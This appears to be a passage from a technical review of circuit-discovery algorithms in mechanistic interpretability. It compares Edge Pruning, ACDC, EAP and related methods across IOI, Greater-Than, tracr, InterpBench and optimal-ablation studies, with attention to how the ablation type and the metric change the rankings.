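Bhaskar and colleagues introduced Edge Pruning and compared it with ACDC and plain EAP on four tasks in GPT-2 small. Edge Pruning did best overall on both KL divergence and the task metric. But its training objective was KL divergence, so its lead on that measure might come from the objective rather than a better search. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) also puts Edge Pruning ahead of EAP on both measures, although the order of the other two methods in that comparison depends on the measure.

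### Prompts and baselines

Two of the four tasks are versions of IOI. One uses a single sentence template, as the ACDC study did, with 50 prompts each for training, validation and testing. The other mixes 30 templates, with 200 prompts each for training and validation and 36,084 for testing. Greater-Than has 150 prompts each for training and validation and 12,240 for testing. The fourth task, Gendered Pronouns, uses prompts such as "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't", after which the model should prefer "he" to "she". It has 150 prompts each for training and validation and 378 for testing. Edge Pruning needs separate test prompts because it fits tens of thousands of mask values to at most 200 training prompts and could easily overfit.

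Edge Pruning replaced the activations on removed edges with activations from corrupted prompts, and Bhaskar and colleagues did the same when they evaluated the finished circuits. They corrupted each prompt by keeping its template and replacing its names or years with those from another random example.

The Edge Pruning paper doesn't state which objective ACDC and EAP used. ACDC's default is KL divergence, which plain EAP can't use, so EAP presumably used the task metric. If ACDC used its default and EAP used the task metric, Edge Pruning differs from ACDC only in how it searches, but differs from EAP in its objective as well.

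Bhaskar and colleagues left out SP and HISP, saying that Conmy and colleagues had found them much worse than ACDC. This overstates the gap for SP, which, with corrupted activations, came close behind ACDC under KL divergence and ahead of it under the task metric. The comparison also lacks EAP-IG, which came out the same year.

### Results on the four tasks

The task metric is logit difference, except on Greater-Than, where it is probability difference. The paper plots the results for many circuits at different sparsities and gives few of the values as numbers.

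| Task | Range of sparsity | KL divergence | Task metric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI, one template | 93–99% | Edge Pruning about level at low sparsity, slightly ahead at high | Edge Pruning ahead |
| IOI, 30 templates | 93–99% | Edge Pruning far ahead | Edge Pruning ahead |
| Greater-Than | 96–99.5% | Edge Pruning far ahead | Edge Pruning ahead |
| Gendered Pronouns | 95.5–99% | Edge Pruning slightly ahead at high sparsity | Edge Pruning ahead |

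Switching between the two measures therefore never moves Edge Pruning out of first place, though it changes the size of the lead. On Greater-Than, the measures could also differ less than in the ACDC study, because Bhaskar and colleagues restricted the predictions to the 100 two-digit endings before computing either one. KL divergence thus could not penalise a circuit for predicting something other than a year.

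It is less clear whether ACDC or EAP ranks second, behind Edge Pruning. On IOI with 30 templates, ACDC's circuits had much lower KL divergence than EAP's. On Greater-Than, EAP did better than ACDC in very sparse circuits and still performed reasonably well at 99.5% sparsity. Syed and colleagues ranked EAP above ACDC on IOI, but they scored circuits by their overlap with the manually discovered one.

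ACDC did badly in the sparsest IOI circuits, where its KL divergence rose above 0.69. A circuit that gives each of the two names a probability of one half would score roughly the same, because its KL divergence is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$ when the model gives the correct name a probability of 1.

Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that Gendered Pronouns and the single-template version of IOI are simple enough that testing edges one at a time, or using a linear estimate, works well. This would explain why Edge Pruning's lead in KL divergence is large only on the other two tasks.

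The main claim about circuit size comes from IOI with 30 templates, where an Edge Pruning circuit at 98.8% sparsity matched an ACDC circuit at 96.8% on both KL divergence and logit difference. The Edge Pruning circuit kept 1.2% of the edges (roughly 400), while the ACDC circuit kept 3.2% (roughly 1,050), more than 2.65 times as many. This compares one pair of circuits on one of the tasks where Edge Pruning did best, so the difference in size is probably not typical.

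### More prompts

Bhaskar and colleagues also varied the number of prompts available to each algorithm on IOI, holding sparsity at about 96.6%, or some 1,100 edges. These are the KL divergences:

| Prompts used in the search | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.92 | 3.47 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 0.88 | 3.66 | 0.22 |
| 100,000 | Not run | 3.78 | 0.20 |

ACDC already took more than 11 hours with 400 prompts. More prompts helped ACDC and Edge Pruning slightly but didn't help EAP, which suggests that EAP is limited by its linear estimate or its objective rather than by too little data.

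The table doesn't include logit differences, which could make EAP look much better, as they did for circuit A in the three-token example. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP's IOI circuits of similar size kept about 60% of the model's logit difference, although they used different prompts.

### Agreement with known circuits

Edge Pruning has no clear advantage at recovering the hand-found circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues computed AUCs for components, not edges. On IOI, Edge Pruning scored 0.826 and ACDC 0.811. On Greater-Than, ACDC scored higher, at 0.960 against 0.925, even though Edge Pruning's circuits reproduced the model better on both output measures.

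Edge Pruning may sometimes find a substitute for part of the reference circuit, which would lower its AUC. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained it from 12 random starting points on each of three tasks, the KL divergence hardly varied, but two circuits for the same task typically shared 40% to 70% of their edges (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit).

The Edge Pruning paper also tests two of the small tracr models. One model reports what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x, and the other reverses a list. With zero ablation, Edge Pruning recovered both circuits perfectly. ACDC also scores perfectly on tracr models with zero ablation, so this result doesn't favor either method. Edge Pruning needed some tuning on the list-reversing model, where the sparsity penalty was at first easy to set too low or too high. Training for 6,000 steps solved this.

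### CodeLlama-13B

The largest run used CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges, on Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". Bhaskar and colleagues searched for one circuit using an instruction-only prompt and another using a prompt with three worked examples.

| | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
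| Circuit found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Circuit found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit has less than 0.04% of the model's edges and nearly matches the model's accuracy on its own kind of prompt. The researchers infer from the overlap between the circuits that the model handles both kinds of prompt largely with the same mechanism.

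Accuracy overstates how closely the circuit matches the model. With the instruction prompt, their accuracies differed by 2.75 points, but they gave the same answer on only 90% of prompts. If every answer was either true or false, the model must have been right and the circuit wrong on about 6.4% of prompts, and the reverse on about 3.6%. These disagreements partly cancel in the accuracy totals.

Bhaskar and colleagues did not run ACDC or EAP on this model, and they reported no KL divergence or logit difference for it. The run shows that Edge Pruning works at this scale, but not which algorithm is better there.

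### Does training on KL divergence explain the lead?

Edge Pruning optimizes its mask to reduce KL divergence, the metric reported in the main plots. This can favor it in the comparison, especially against EAP, which had to use a different metric. The concern is weaker for ACDC, whose default search is also designed to keep KL divergence low.

Training on KL divergence doesn't guarantee a good logit difference, as circuit B in the three-token example showed, but Edge Pruning still came first on the task metric in all four tasks. If EAP used that metric as its objective, it did worse than Edge Pruning even on the metric it targeted.

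This doesn't settle the matter, because a circuit that matches the model's whole distribution closely enough must also match its logit difference. KL divergence might be the better objective for finding circuits, whichever algorithm uses it. The same question remains open in *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025), which learns masks with a KL loss but replaces removed signals with random noise. On IOI and Greater-Than, its edge circuits beat those of ACDC and EAP on both KL divergence and the task metric. The paper scores the circuits with activations from corrupted prompts, so at least IBCircuit's lead can't come from searching and scoring with the same ablation. When the methods selected whole components instead of edges, though, ACDC did better on small Greater-Than circuits.

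In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test on IOI by giving ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning the same objective, KL divergence. They then scored the circuits by normalised logit difference, where 1 matches the full model, under three ablations, one of which replaces signals with constants trained to keep KL divergence low. They also measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model on prompts the model gets wrong.

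| Algorithm | Edges | Resample | Mean | Trained constants | Model errors reproduced (resample) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACDC | 402 | 0.887 | 1.167 | 0.869 | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 | 0.905 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 | 1.002 | 1.486 | 0.971 | 17.6% |

The edge counts are the best evidence that Edge Pruning searches better than EAP-IG, at least on this task. For both algorithms, Zhang and colleagues picked the smallest circuit they had tested that scored at least 0.85 on validation prompts under resample ablation. EAP-IG needed about 25 times as many edges to reach that score, despite having the same objective. The exact ratio depends on which sizes they tested. They did not choose the ACDC circuit by this rule, but it is larger than Edge Pruning's, and its score under resample ablation is further from 1.

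However, the ranking depends heavily on the ablation used for scoring. Edge Pruning is closest to the full model under resample ablation and furthest from it under mean ablation, where its circuit separates the two names almost 50% more strongly than the model does. Both columns score the same circuits. Edge Pruning tuned all its masks jointly while corrupted prompts supplied the signals on the missing edges, so its circuits may rely on those particular signals.

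Edge Pruning's circuits are also the worst at reproducing the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on fewer than 1% of the prompts, so its mistakes have little effect on the average KL divergence or logit difference. EAP-IG's advantage may be mostly due to its keeping so many more edges. Circuit size is a less convincing explanation for ACDC's smaller advantage over Edge Pruning.

### Later comparisons

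Haider and colleagues give the fullest table, which compares their own method with EAP, Edge Pruning and DiscoGP. Their method learns masks over parts of the model, from whole blocks down to single neurons. DiscoGP masks both edges and individual weights, and it uses zero ablation.

| Task | Measure | EAP | Edge Pruning | DiscoGP | Node pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | KL divergence | 2.447 | 0.169 | 6.687 | 0.466 |
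| IOI | Logit difference | −0.181 | 3.618 | 8.750 | 5.012 |
| Gendered Pronouns | KL divergence | 0.148 | 0.070 | 5.090 | 0.337 |
| Gendered Pronouns | Logit difference | 2.564 | 3.983 | 5.375 | 4.735 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.086 | 0.044 | 2.812 | 0.048 |
| Greater-Than | Probability difference | 0.374 | 0.395 | 0.018 | 0.371 |

Edge Pruning beats EAP on both KL divergence and logit difference in all three tasks. It also removes more attention heads than EAP in each task, so its better scores don't come from keeping more heads. The two measures rank the methods differently when DiscoGP and node pruning are included. On IOI and Gendered Pronouns, DiscoGP has the worst KL divergence but the highest logit difference, and node pruning does worse than Edge Pruning on KL divergence but better on logit difference.

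These reversals depend on counting a higher logit difference as better. Other studies report that GPT-2 small's own logit difference on IOI is between about 3.6 and 4.1. Edge Pruning's 3.618 is near the bottom of that range, while node pruning and DiscoGP exceed it. Ranking the four methods by distance from any value in that range gives the same order as KL divergence. Node pruning's high value is unsurprising because its training loss includes a term that rewards a larger logit difference up to a set margin.

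EAP's IOI result looks unreliable. Its accuracy is 0.000, which by the paper's definition means that none of the 1,000 test prompts had a positive logit difference, yet the average difference is only slightly negative. The comparison also may not be a full rerun, because the running times Haider and colleagues report for EAP and Edge Pruning, 21 and 2,756 seconds, are identical to those in the original Edge Pruning study.

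EAP does far better on IOI in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025). At about 94% sparsity, its logit difference is 3.13, against 3.48 for Edge Pruning. The paper gives no KL divergence for EAP, so we can't tell whether the two measures agree on that pair. It gives both measures for a hybrid that uses EAP to discard most edges and then runs Edge Pruning on the rest. Edge Pruning is ahead on logit difference, 3.48 to 3.42, and the hybrid is ahead on KL divergence, 0.188 to 0.190. The ranking therefore reverses, but the KL gap is only 0.002, and in the original study Edge Pruning's KL divergence on IOI varied by about 0.03 between random starting points. In practice, the two methods differ in speed, with the hybrid taking 46% less time.

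Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, started Edge Pruning from EAP-IG's scores and compared the result with EAP-IG alone. They report no KL divergence, but they score logit difference in two ways, one that rewards high values and one that measures distance from the full model. On IOI in GPT-2 small, adding Edge Pruning raised the first score from 1.89 to 2.37 but made the second slightly worse, from 0.02 to 0.03. Even when logit difference is the only measure, which method ranks higher can depend on whether the score rewards a circuit for exceeding the full model.

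## Models whose circuit is known in advance: tracr and InterpBench

If an algorithm disagrees with a reference circuit that researchers found by hand, either could be wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing algorithms on networks built around a known circuit. Tracr is a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a small transformer. For *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues instead trained transformers to use a circuit chosen in advance. Even when the circuit is known, the type of ablation still affects which edges count as part of it.

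### Three algorithms on compiled models

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, SP and HISP on two tracr models. The first, x-proportion, computes the share of tokens so far that are the letter x, so the input a, x, b, x produces 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5. The second, reverse, outputs a list in reverse order. Their reference circuits have 10 and 15 edges, respectively. The only objective was the squared distance from the correct output, so these results can show the effect of ablation type but not of choosing KL divergence over logit difference. They created corrupted inputs by shuffling the dataset so that each input was paired with a different one.

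The table gives the edge-level AUCs.

| Model | Replacement value | ACDC | SP | HISP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-proportion | Corrupted input | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| X-proportion | Zeros | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| Reverse | Corrupted input | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |
| Reverse | Zeros | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

On reverse, HISP comes first with corrupted inputs and last with zeros. ACDC gains 0.8 from the switch to zeros, although the same switch lowered its average on the language-model tasks. (The paper's main text says that ACDC beats both other methods on reverse. That is true with zeros, but the passage is about corrupted inputs.)

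HISP's scores are again identical under both ablations, though a coincidence is easier to believe here than in GPT-2 small, because such tiny models allow few different rankings. Even if HISP's score with zeros is wrong, the order on reverse still changes as long as 0.577 is its real score with corrupted inputs. ACDC is well behind HISP with corrupted inputs but at least level with it with zeros, where ACDC scores the maximum of 1.000.

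ACDC's very low score of 0.200 may come from missing reference edges rather than choosing wrong ones. Under the pessimistic rule for joining points, an algorithm that found 3 of the 15 reference edges and no wrong ones would score exactly 0.200. ACDC could have dropped reference edges because removing them had too little effect on its metric.

With zero ablation, SP ranks the components of both models perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. It scores lower on edges because its circuit includes every edge between the components it keeps, even the useless ones.

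### The edge that carries only positions

Miller and colleagues attribute the low scores with corrupted inputs to how the x-proportion program works. The model has two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP, but the program uses only the input, the first MLP, the second head and the output. One reference edge runs directly from the input to the second head, and the model uses it only for the position of each token.

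Positions are the same in every input. If $p$ is the positional part of the signal, the two ablations change it by

$$\text{resample: } p - p = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{zero: } 0 - p = -p$$

Resampling replaces the positions with identical positions, so the output stays the same and ACDC deletes the edge. Zero ablation destroys the positions, so ACDC has to keep the edge. Mean ablation would act like resampling here if the average were taken separately at each position.

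The same program has a different correct circuit under each ablation. Conmy and colleagues' reference circuit includes the edge, so it is correct for zero ablation. When they searched with corrupted inputs, the algorithms lost points for leaving out the edge, even though it made no difference in those searches.

Conmy and colleagues knew about this problem. They report in their appendix that they randomised the positional embeddings in the corrupted inputs, because otherwise they recovered none of the components that depend only on position. The replacement positions would then differ from the originals, so the edge should matter under resampling too, which makes ACDC's low scores of 0.679 and 0.200 hard to explain. Perhaps they randomised positions only in a separate experiment on individual neurons, which used different code and recovered exactly the parts that the program needs.

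### From a ranking to a tie

Miller and colleagues reran the three algorithms after changing SP and HISP to work on edges. SP now learns a mask value for each edge, and HISP now estimates the effect of ablating each edge, which makes HISP very similar to EAP.

All three algorithms used or approximated resample ablation. Miller and colleagues compared the resulting circuits with the original reference circuit and with a new one containing only the edges that matter under resampling. None of the algorithms fully recovered the original reference, but all three recovered the new one perfectly on both x-proportion and reverse, so the ranking became a three-way tie.

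The edge versions of SP and HISP took part in both comparisons, so the new reference produced the tie. This is strong evidence that the mismatch between ablations caused the earlier failures. That explanation also fits the zero-ablation results, where the original reference is correct and ACDC recovers it perfectly. Bhaskar and colleagues likewise used zero ablation when Edge Pruning recovered both circuits.

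The tie is weak evidence about which algorithm is best, because these models are so easy that every algorithm gets a perfect score once the ablations match. The models are useful for catching a faulty experimental setup, but telling good algorithms apart requires a harder test.

### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts has a best circuit only once the researcher specifies the ablation and the metric. For x-proportion, the zero-ablation circuit is correct if the researcher counts working out token positions as part of the task. Otherwise, the resampling circuit is correct.

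Whether a circuit without that edge is incomplete depends on whether positions count as part of the task. The known program uses positions, so someone who wants to recover the whole program could reasonably call the circuit incomplete. For that purpose, resampling is a poor test unless the corrupted inputs have different positions, as in Conmy and colleagues' fix. Randomising the positions is itself a decision to count them as part of the task.

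The argument is also limited, because zero and resample ablation disagree mainly about information that stays the same across prompts. If an edge carries information that varies between prompts and changes the answer, both ablations should usually detect the edge. In a compiled model, the shared information is little more than token positions, whereas in GPT-2 it includes grammar and everything else that a sentence template fixes. The choice of ablation should therefore matter more in language models than in compiled ones.

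An example from Pythia-2.8B shows how much the ablation can change what a circuit has to do. The model reads a prompt such as "Fact: Phil Simms plays the sport of" and has to choose between football, baseball and basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced every signal with its mean, the model was left guessing and got about 33% right. With resampling it got 0%, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, and the model answered for that athlete. A published circuit for this task also scored 0% under resampling, but did far better under mean ablation. Under resampling, a circuit has to overcome evidence for a wrong answer as well as supply evidence for the right one. (The researchers who found the circuit were only trying to locate where the model recalls the sport, so the low score doesn't contradict them.)

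### Testing the hand-found IOI circuit

Miller and colleagues also tested how much the score of the manually found IOI circuit depends on the evaluation method. They compared ablating heads with ablating edges, mean ablation with resample ablation, and using the circuit's token positions with ignoring them.

Ignoring token positions lowered the scores. Resampling also lowered them, but the difference was significant only for heads ($p = 0.00001$). Ablating edges instead of heads raised the scores. The median was well above 100% for edges ablated at the circuit's own token positions, the setting that most closely matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described. The extra connections that head ablation leaves intact must therefore favour the wrong name on balance.

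Several smaller choices mattered as well:

- The score under mean ablation rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per sentence template.
- The circuit scored higher on sentences that mention the repeated name first than on those that mention the other name first.
- The middle half of the individual prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Such extreme scores can arise when the full model barely prefers either name, because its logit difference is the denominator.

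Miller and colleagues suggest that Wang and colleagues might have included different edges if they had seen scores above 100% or below 0%. This is plausible, since people who search for circuits by hand use such scores to decide when to stop. But because all of these tests score one fixed circuit, they show that the ablation can change a circuit's score a great deal, but not whether it changes which algorithm ranks first.

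### Did Miller and colleagues find reversed rankings?

In the 2026 paper on their toolkit CircuitKIT, Seth and colleagues repeatedly cite Miller and colleagues for the claim that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. The cited paper doesn't show this, because its experiments on IOI, Docstring and the sports task test circuits that people had already found and don't run any discovery algorithms.

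The tracr experiment does compare algorithms, but it doesn't show a reversal in their ranking either. The algorithms search with resample ablation throughout, and the two sets of curves differ in the reference circuit. All three algorithms are perfect against the matching reference, so they tie there, which doesn't reverse any order they had against the other reference.

The claim is still true, but other results support it better. In Conmy and colleagues' results on the reverse task, HISP is ahead of ACDC with corrupted inputs but behind it with zero ablation. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the ablation used for scoring on IOI, Edge Pruning went from closest to the full model to furthest from it. Miller and colleagues' result instead suggests that some apparent differences between algorithms disappear when the search and the reference use the same ablation.

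### How InterpBench plants a circuit

Tracr models are also unlike trained networks, because most of their weights and activations are zero. Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench to provide models with known circuits but more realistic weights. It contains 86 small transformers, and the 2024 comparison of algorithms uses 16 of them. Each carries out one simple program, such as removing repeated tokens or detecting spam keywords.

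The training uses a tracr model as a template for a new transformer. Each head or MLP that the program uses has a counterpart in the same layer of the new transformer. The new transformer has up to four heads per layer, usually more than the template has, so some of its heads have no counterpart and should not be part of the circuit.

Training then combines three losses. Let $T$ be the template and $N$ the new network, and write $N(b; V \leftarrow s)$ for the output of $N$ on input $b$ when component $V$ takes its value from another input $s$. The first loss compares the two networks after the same replacement:

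$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \text{Loss}\big(T(b; V \leftarrow s),\; N(b; V' \leftarrow s)\big)$$

Here $V'$ is the partner of $V$. This loss teaches each partner to do the job of its counterpart in the template. The second loss applies to a component $W$ that has no partner:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N(b; W \leftarrow s)\big)$$

where $y_b$ is the correct output for $b$. It penalises the network if resampling $W$ changes the answer. The third loss is the ordinary one for giving correct answers when nothing is replaced.

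The second loss is new. Gupta and colleagues found that networks trained with an earlier method that lacked this loss often used components outside the intended circuit. They trained the 16 main models until replacements inside and outside the circuit had the intended effect on every validation input.

InterpBench models are much closer to ordinary networks than tracr models are. For one task, the KL divergence between the weight distributions of the InterpBench model and an ordinarily trained transformer was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the tracr model and the same transformer. ACDC's edge-level AUC was at least as high on the tracr models as on the InterpBench models in all but five cases, so InterpBench also seems to be the harder test.

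### A known circuit still depends on the ablation

Both replacement losses use resampling, so training makes the components outside the circuit irrelevant under resampling specifically. These components can still add a constant that the rest of the network relies on. One of the models computes the share of opening brackets so far minus the share of closing ones. Neither resampling nor mean-ablating an outside component ever changed its output noticeably, but zero-ablating the median outside component changed the output on 75% of inputs.

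This is the same problem as the positional edge in x-proportion. Gupta and colleagues say the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, but also point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

Ablating all the components outside the circuit together lowers accuracy even with mean ablation, to an average of 86% over the 14 classification models, compared with 80% for zero ablation. Training had resampled only one outside component at a time, so it didn't rule out components that matter only in combination. For the models they added later, Gupta and colleagues resampled a random half of the outside components together. In 2026, Geng and colleagues reused ten of these later models and found that, under resampling, the planted circuits agreed with the full model at least 97% of the time.

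### The 2024 ranking

Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC, SP, Edge-SP, EAP and EAP-IG by edge-level AUC. For classification tasks, ACDC and both versions of SP used KL divergence, while EAP and EAP-IG used cross-entropy, the negative log probability of the correct answer. For the two regression tasks, ACDC and both versions of SP used squared-error distance, while EAP and EAP-IG used absolute error. None of the five methods used logit difference.

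The paper doesn't state which replacement values the algorithms used in the search. This matters because the planted circuit is reliable only under some ablations. In *MIB (2025)*, a later benchmark, circuits found with corrupted inputs did better than those found with mean ablation.

ACDC did best overall. The table compares it with each of the other algorithms. The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen AUC from ACDC's results is higher than one from the other algorithm's, with ties counted as half.

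| Algorithm compared with ACDC | p-value | Chance that ACDC is higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edge-SP | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |
| SP | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |

The first row looks odd because a chance of 0.54 is close to a coin flip. The paper names the Mann-Whitney test, which treats the two sets of AUCs as independent. With 16 models per algorithm, that test would give a p-value of about 0.7 for a chance of 0.54. The published values instead fit the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two algorithms on the same model. The smallest p-value in the study, 0.000031 for Edge-SP against EAP, equals $2/2^{16}$, the lowest value the signed-rank test can give for 16 pairs. It occurs only when one algorithm wins on all 16 models.

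A paired test makes sense here because some models are harder than others. In such a test, even a small lead can be significant if it is consistent, which would explain the result for Edge-SP. But Gupta and colleagues tested ten pairs of algorithms, and a standard correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005. ACDC's leads over SP and EAP meet that threshold, but its lead over Edge-SP does not.

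They also write that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC because the difference is not significant, but with only 16 models, the test could easily miss a modest difference. By the measure in the last column, EAP-IG is slightly further behind ACDC than Edge-SP is. ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge-SP are probably close together, with SP behind them and EAP clearly last.

### Does the order match the hand-found circuits?

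ACDC also narrowly beat SP on the hand-found circuits when both used KL divergence and corrupted prompts. InterpBench gives much stronger evidence for ACDC, at least on small models that run simple algorithms. However, much of the gap seems to come from SP selecting whole components rather than edges, because Edge-SP nearly closes it. The comparison doesn't include HISP, so it can't show whether HISP's good results with the task metric would recur.

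EAP's last place conflicts with Syed and colleagues' results, in which it beat ACDC on two of three hand-found circuits. The objective may be part of the reason. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their models were very small, and suggest that this is because they trained the models to perfect accuracy. Cross-entropy makes this problem worse. Its gradient with respect to the logit of token $t$ is

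$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_t} = P(t) - y_t$$

where $y_t$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.999, the gradient for that answer is only −0.001. This is almost the same failure that plain EAP has with KL divergence, where the gradient is exactly zero. The gradient of logit difference, by contrast, doesn't shrink as the model becomes more confident.

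Small gradients wouldn't change the ranking if they shrank every edge's score equally. But scores averaged over many inputs would depend mostly on the few where the model is least certain. EAP-IG avoids much of this problem by also taking gradients on partly corrupted inputs, where the model is usually less certain of the original answer. This is consistent with its much better performance here.

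Rerunning EAP with logit difference on the 14 classification models would show how much of its poor result comes from the objective. Without that rerun, InterpBench shows only that EAP with cross-entropy does badly on very confident models. This is weaker evidence against EAP on GPT-2, where Syed and colleagues used the task metric.

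## Changing only the replacement value: optimal ablation and the stability of EAP-IG

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) comes close to isolating the effect of the ablation. It compares four algorithms under four ablations, using KL divergence throughout, and the same algorithm came first under every ablation. Li and Janson also introduce a new replacement value, a constant fitted to reduce the model's performance as little as possible, and argue that the usual values make components look more important than they are.

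### The best constant

Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant $a^*$ that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_X\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_M(X)\,\|\,P_{M,a}(X)\big)$$

Here $P_M(X)$ is the full model's output on prompt $X$, and $P_{M,a}(X)$ is its output when the component's value is fixed at $a$. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

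They argue that replacing a signal can do two kinds of harm. Deletion is the loss of the information the signal carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm from the information the new value carries instead, which may point to a different prompt or conflict with the remaining signals. Only deletion reflects how much the model needs the component.

Suppose a component's output $a$ determines whether the model answers Mary or John. The correct answer is Mary on three quarters of prompts, where $a = 1$, and John on the rest, where $a = 3$. John's logit minus Mary's is $4.6(a - 2)$, so the model gives the correct name a probability of 0.99.

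| Replacement | Component's output | Probability of Mary | Average KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best constant | 1.77 | 0.745 | 0.51 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 0.909 | 0.63 |
| Resampled | 1 or 3 | 0.99 or 0.01 | 1.69 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.9999 | 2.29 |

None of the four replacements carries information about the current prompt, so all four delete the same information. With the best constant, the model predicts names according to how common they are. The other three replacements make it too confident, and any KL divergence above 0.51 comes from spoofing.

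The best constant never gives a higher loss than zeros, means or values from randomly chosen prompts. Zeros and means are constants, and the loss from random values is an average of the losses from many constants, so it can't be lower than the smallest of those losses. This guarantee doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because the corrupted prompt is matched to the clean one and may still carry useful information about it.

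Li and Janson ablated each of the 156 attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small and measured the effect on IOI. For the median component, the KL divergence under optimal ablation was 33% of that under mean ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 11% of that under zero ablation. If their argument is right, most of a typical component's measured importance under these three ablations comes from spoofing.

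The ranking of components also depended on the ablation type. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation. An algorithm that searches using zero ablation therefore ranks components by importance in a substantially different order than one using counterfactual ablation.

### Four algorithms under four ablations

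The circuit experiments use IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, with mean, resample, counterfactual and optimal ablation, but not zero ablation. The algorithms are ACDC, EAP, a version of Edge-SP, and a new method called Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS). Li and Janson left Edge Pruning out of the main comparison because it did no better than their Edge-SP in a side experiment.

UGS learns a mask over edges, but it samples the mask values differently from Edge-SP. If $\mathcal{L}(\alpha)$ is the loss when an edge has mask value $\alpha$, then

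$$\mathcal{L}(1) - \mathcal{L}(0) = \int_0^1 \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

The average slope between mask values 0 and 1 therefore equals the effect of restoring the edge. UGS estimates this average by sometimes drawing the mask value uniformly from that range, most often for edges whose inclusion is most uncertain. The estimate becomes approximate when several edges are partly masked at once, so UGS fully keeps or removes most edges.

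UGS found the best circuits at every size, on both tasks and under all four ablations. With counterfactual ablation on IOI, its 385-edge circuit had a KL divergence of 0.220. ACDC's best circuit of similar size had a KL divergence of about 0.42, and ACDC needed about 800 edges to match UGS.

The top-ranked algorithm therefore stayed the same, but the order of the established algorithms is much less clear, because Li and Janson give the results for ACDC, EAP and Edge-SP mainly as plots and do not discuss how these algorithms rank against one another. They also describe EAP as using the gradient of the KL loss, but that gradient is zero in the unablated model, so EAP's scores are rounding errors unless they took the gradient somewhere else.

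The comparison under optimal ablation also favours the two mask-learning methods. The best constants depend on which edges the circuit contains, so ACDC would have to refit them for every edge it tests. Li and Janson instead took the circuits that ACDC and EAP had found with counterfactual ablation and fitted constants to those. UGS and Edge-SP learned their constants during the search. (The MIB benchmark later included a version of EAP that uses optimal ablation.)

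Fitted constants can change a ranking when they are used only for scoring. Zhang and colleagues' IOI comparison used this kind of ablation under the name "trained constants". Edge Pruning's circuit was closest to the full model under resample ablation, but EAP-IG's circuit moved slightly ahead of it with trained constants, although it was much larger.

The replacement value strongly affected how good the circuits looked. At 1,000 edges on IOI, the best circuits under optimal ablation had a KL divergence 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. Resampling did so badly on IOI because the prompts use many sentence templates, so a value taken from the same position in a random prompt often comes from a different kind of word. Greater-Than has a single template, and resampling did far less harm there. Two studies that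 both report "resample ablation" may therefore be running very different tests if only one of them matches the prompts.

### Can a fitted constant do the circuit's work?

A constant chosen to improve the output might restore performance that the circuit doesn't produce by itself. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation could bring out mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for a task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many spare mechanisms.

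Their other reply is that constants can't add any computation that depends on the prompt. To check that fitted constants don't make every circuit look good, they compared UGS circuits with random circuits of similar size, which had 400–500 edges for IOI and 200–300 for Greater-Than. These are the KL divergences:

| Circuit | Optimal | Counterfactual | Mean | Resample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
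| IOI, UGS | 0.176 | 0.191 | 0.264 | 1.779 |
| IOI, random | 2.723 | 4.264 | 4.529 | 6.527 |
| Greater-Than, UGS | 0.029 | 0.021 | 0.033 | 0.056 |
| Greater-Than, random | 0.900 | 1.785 | 1.010 | 2.109 |

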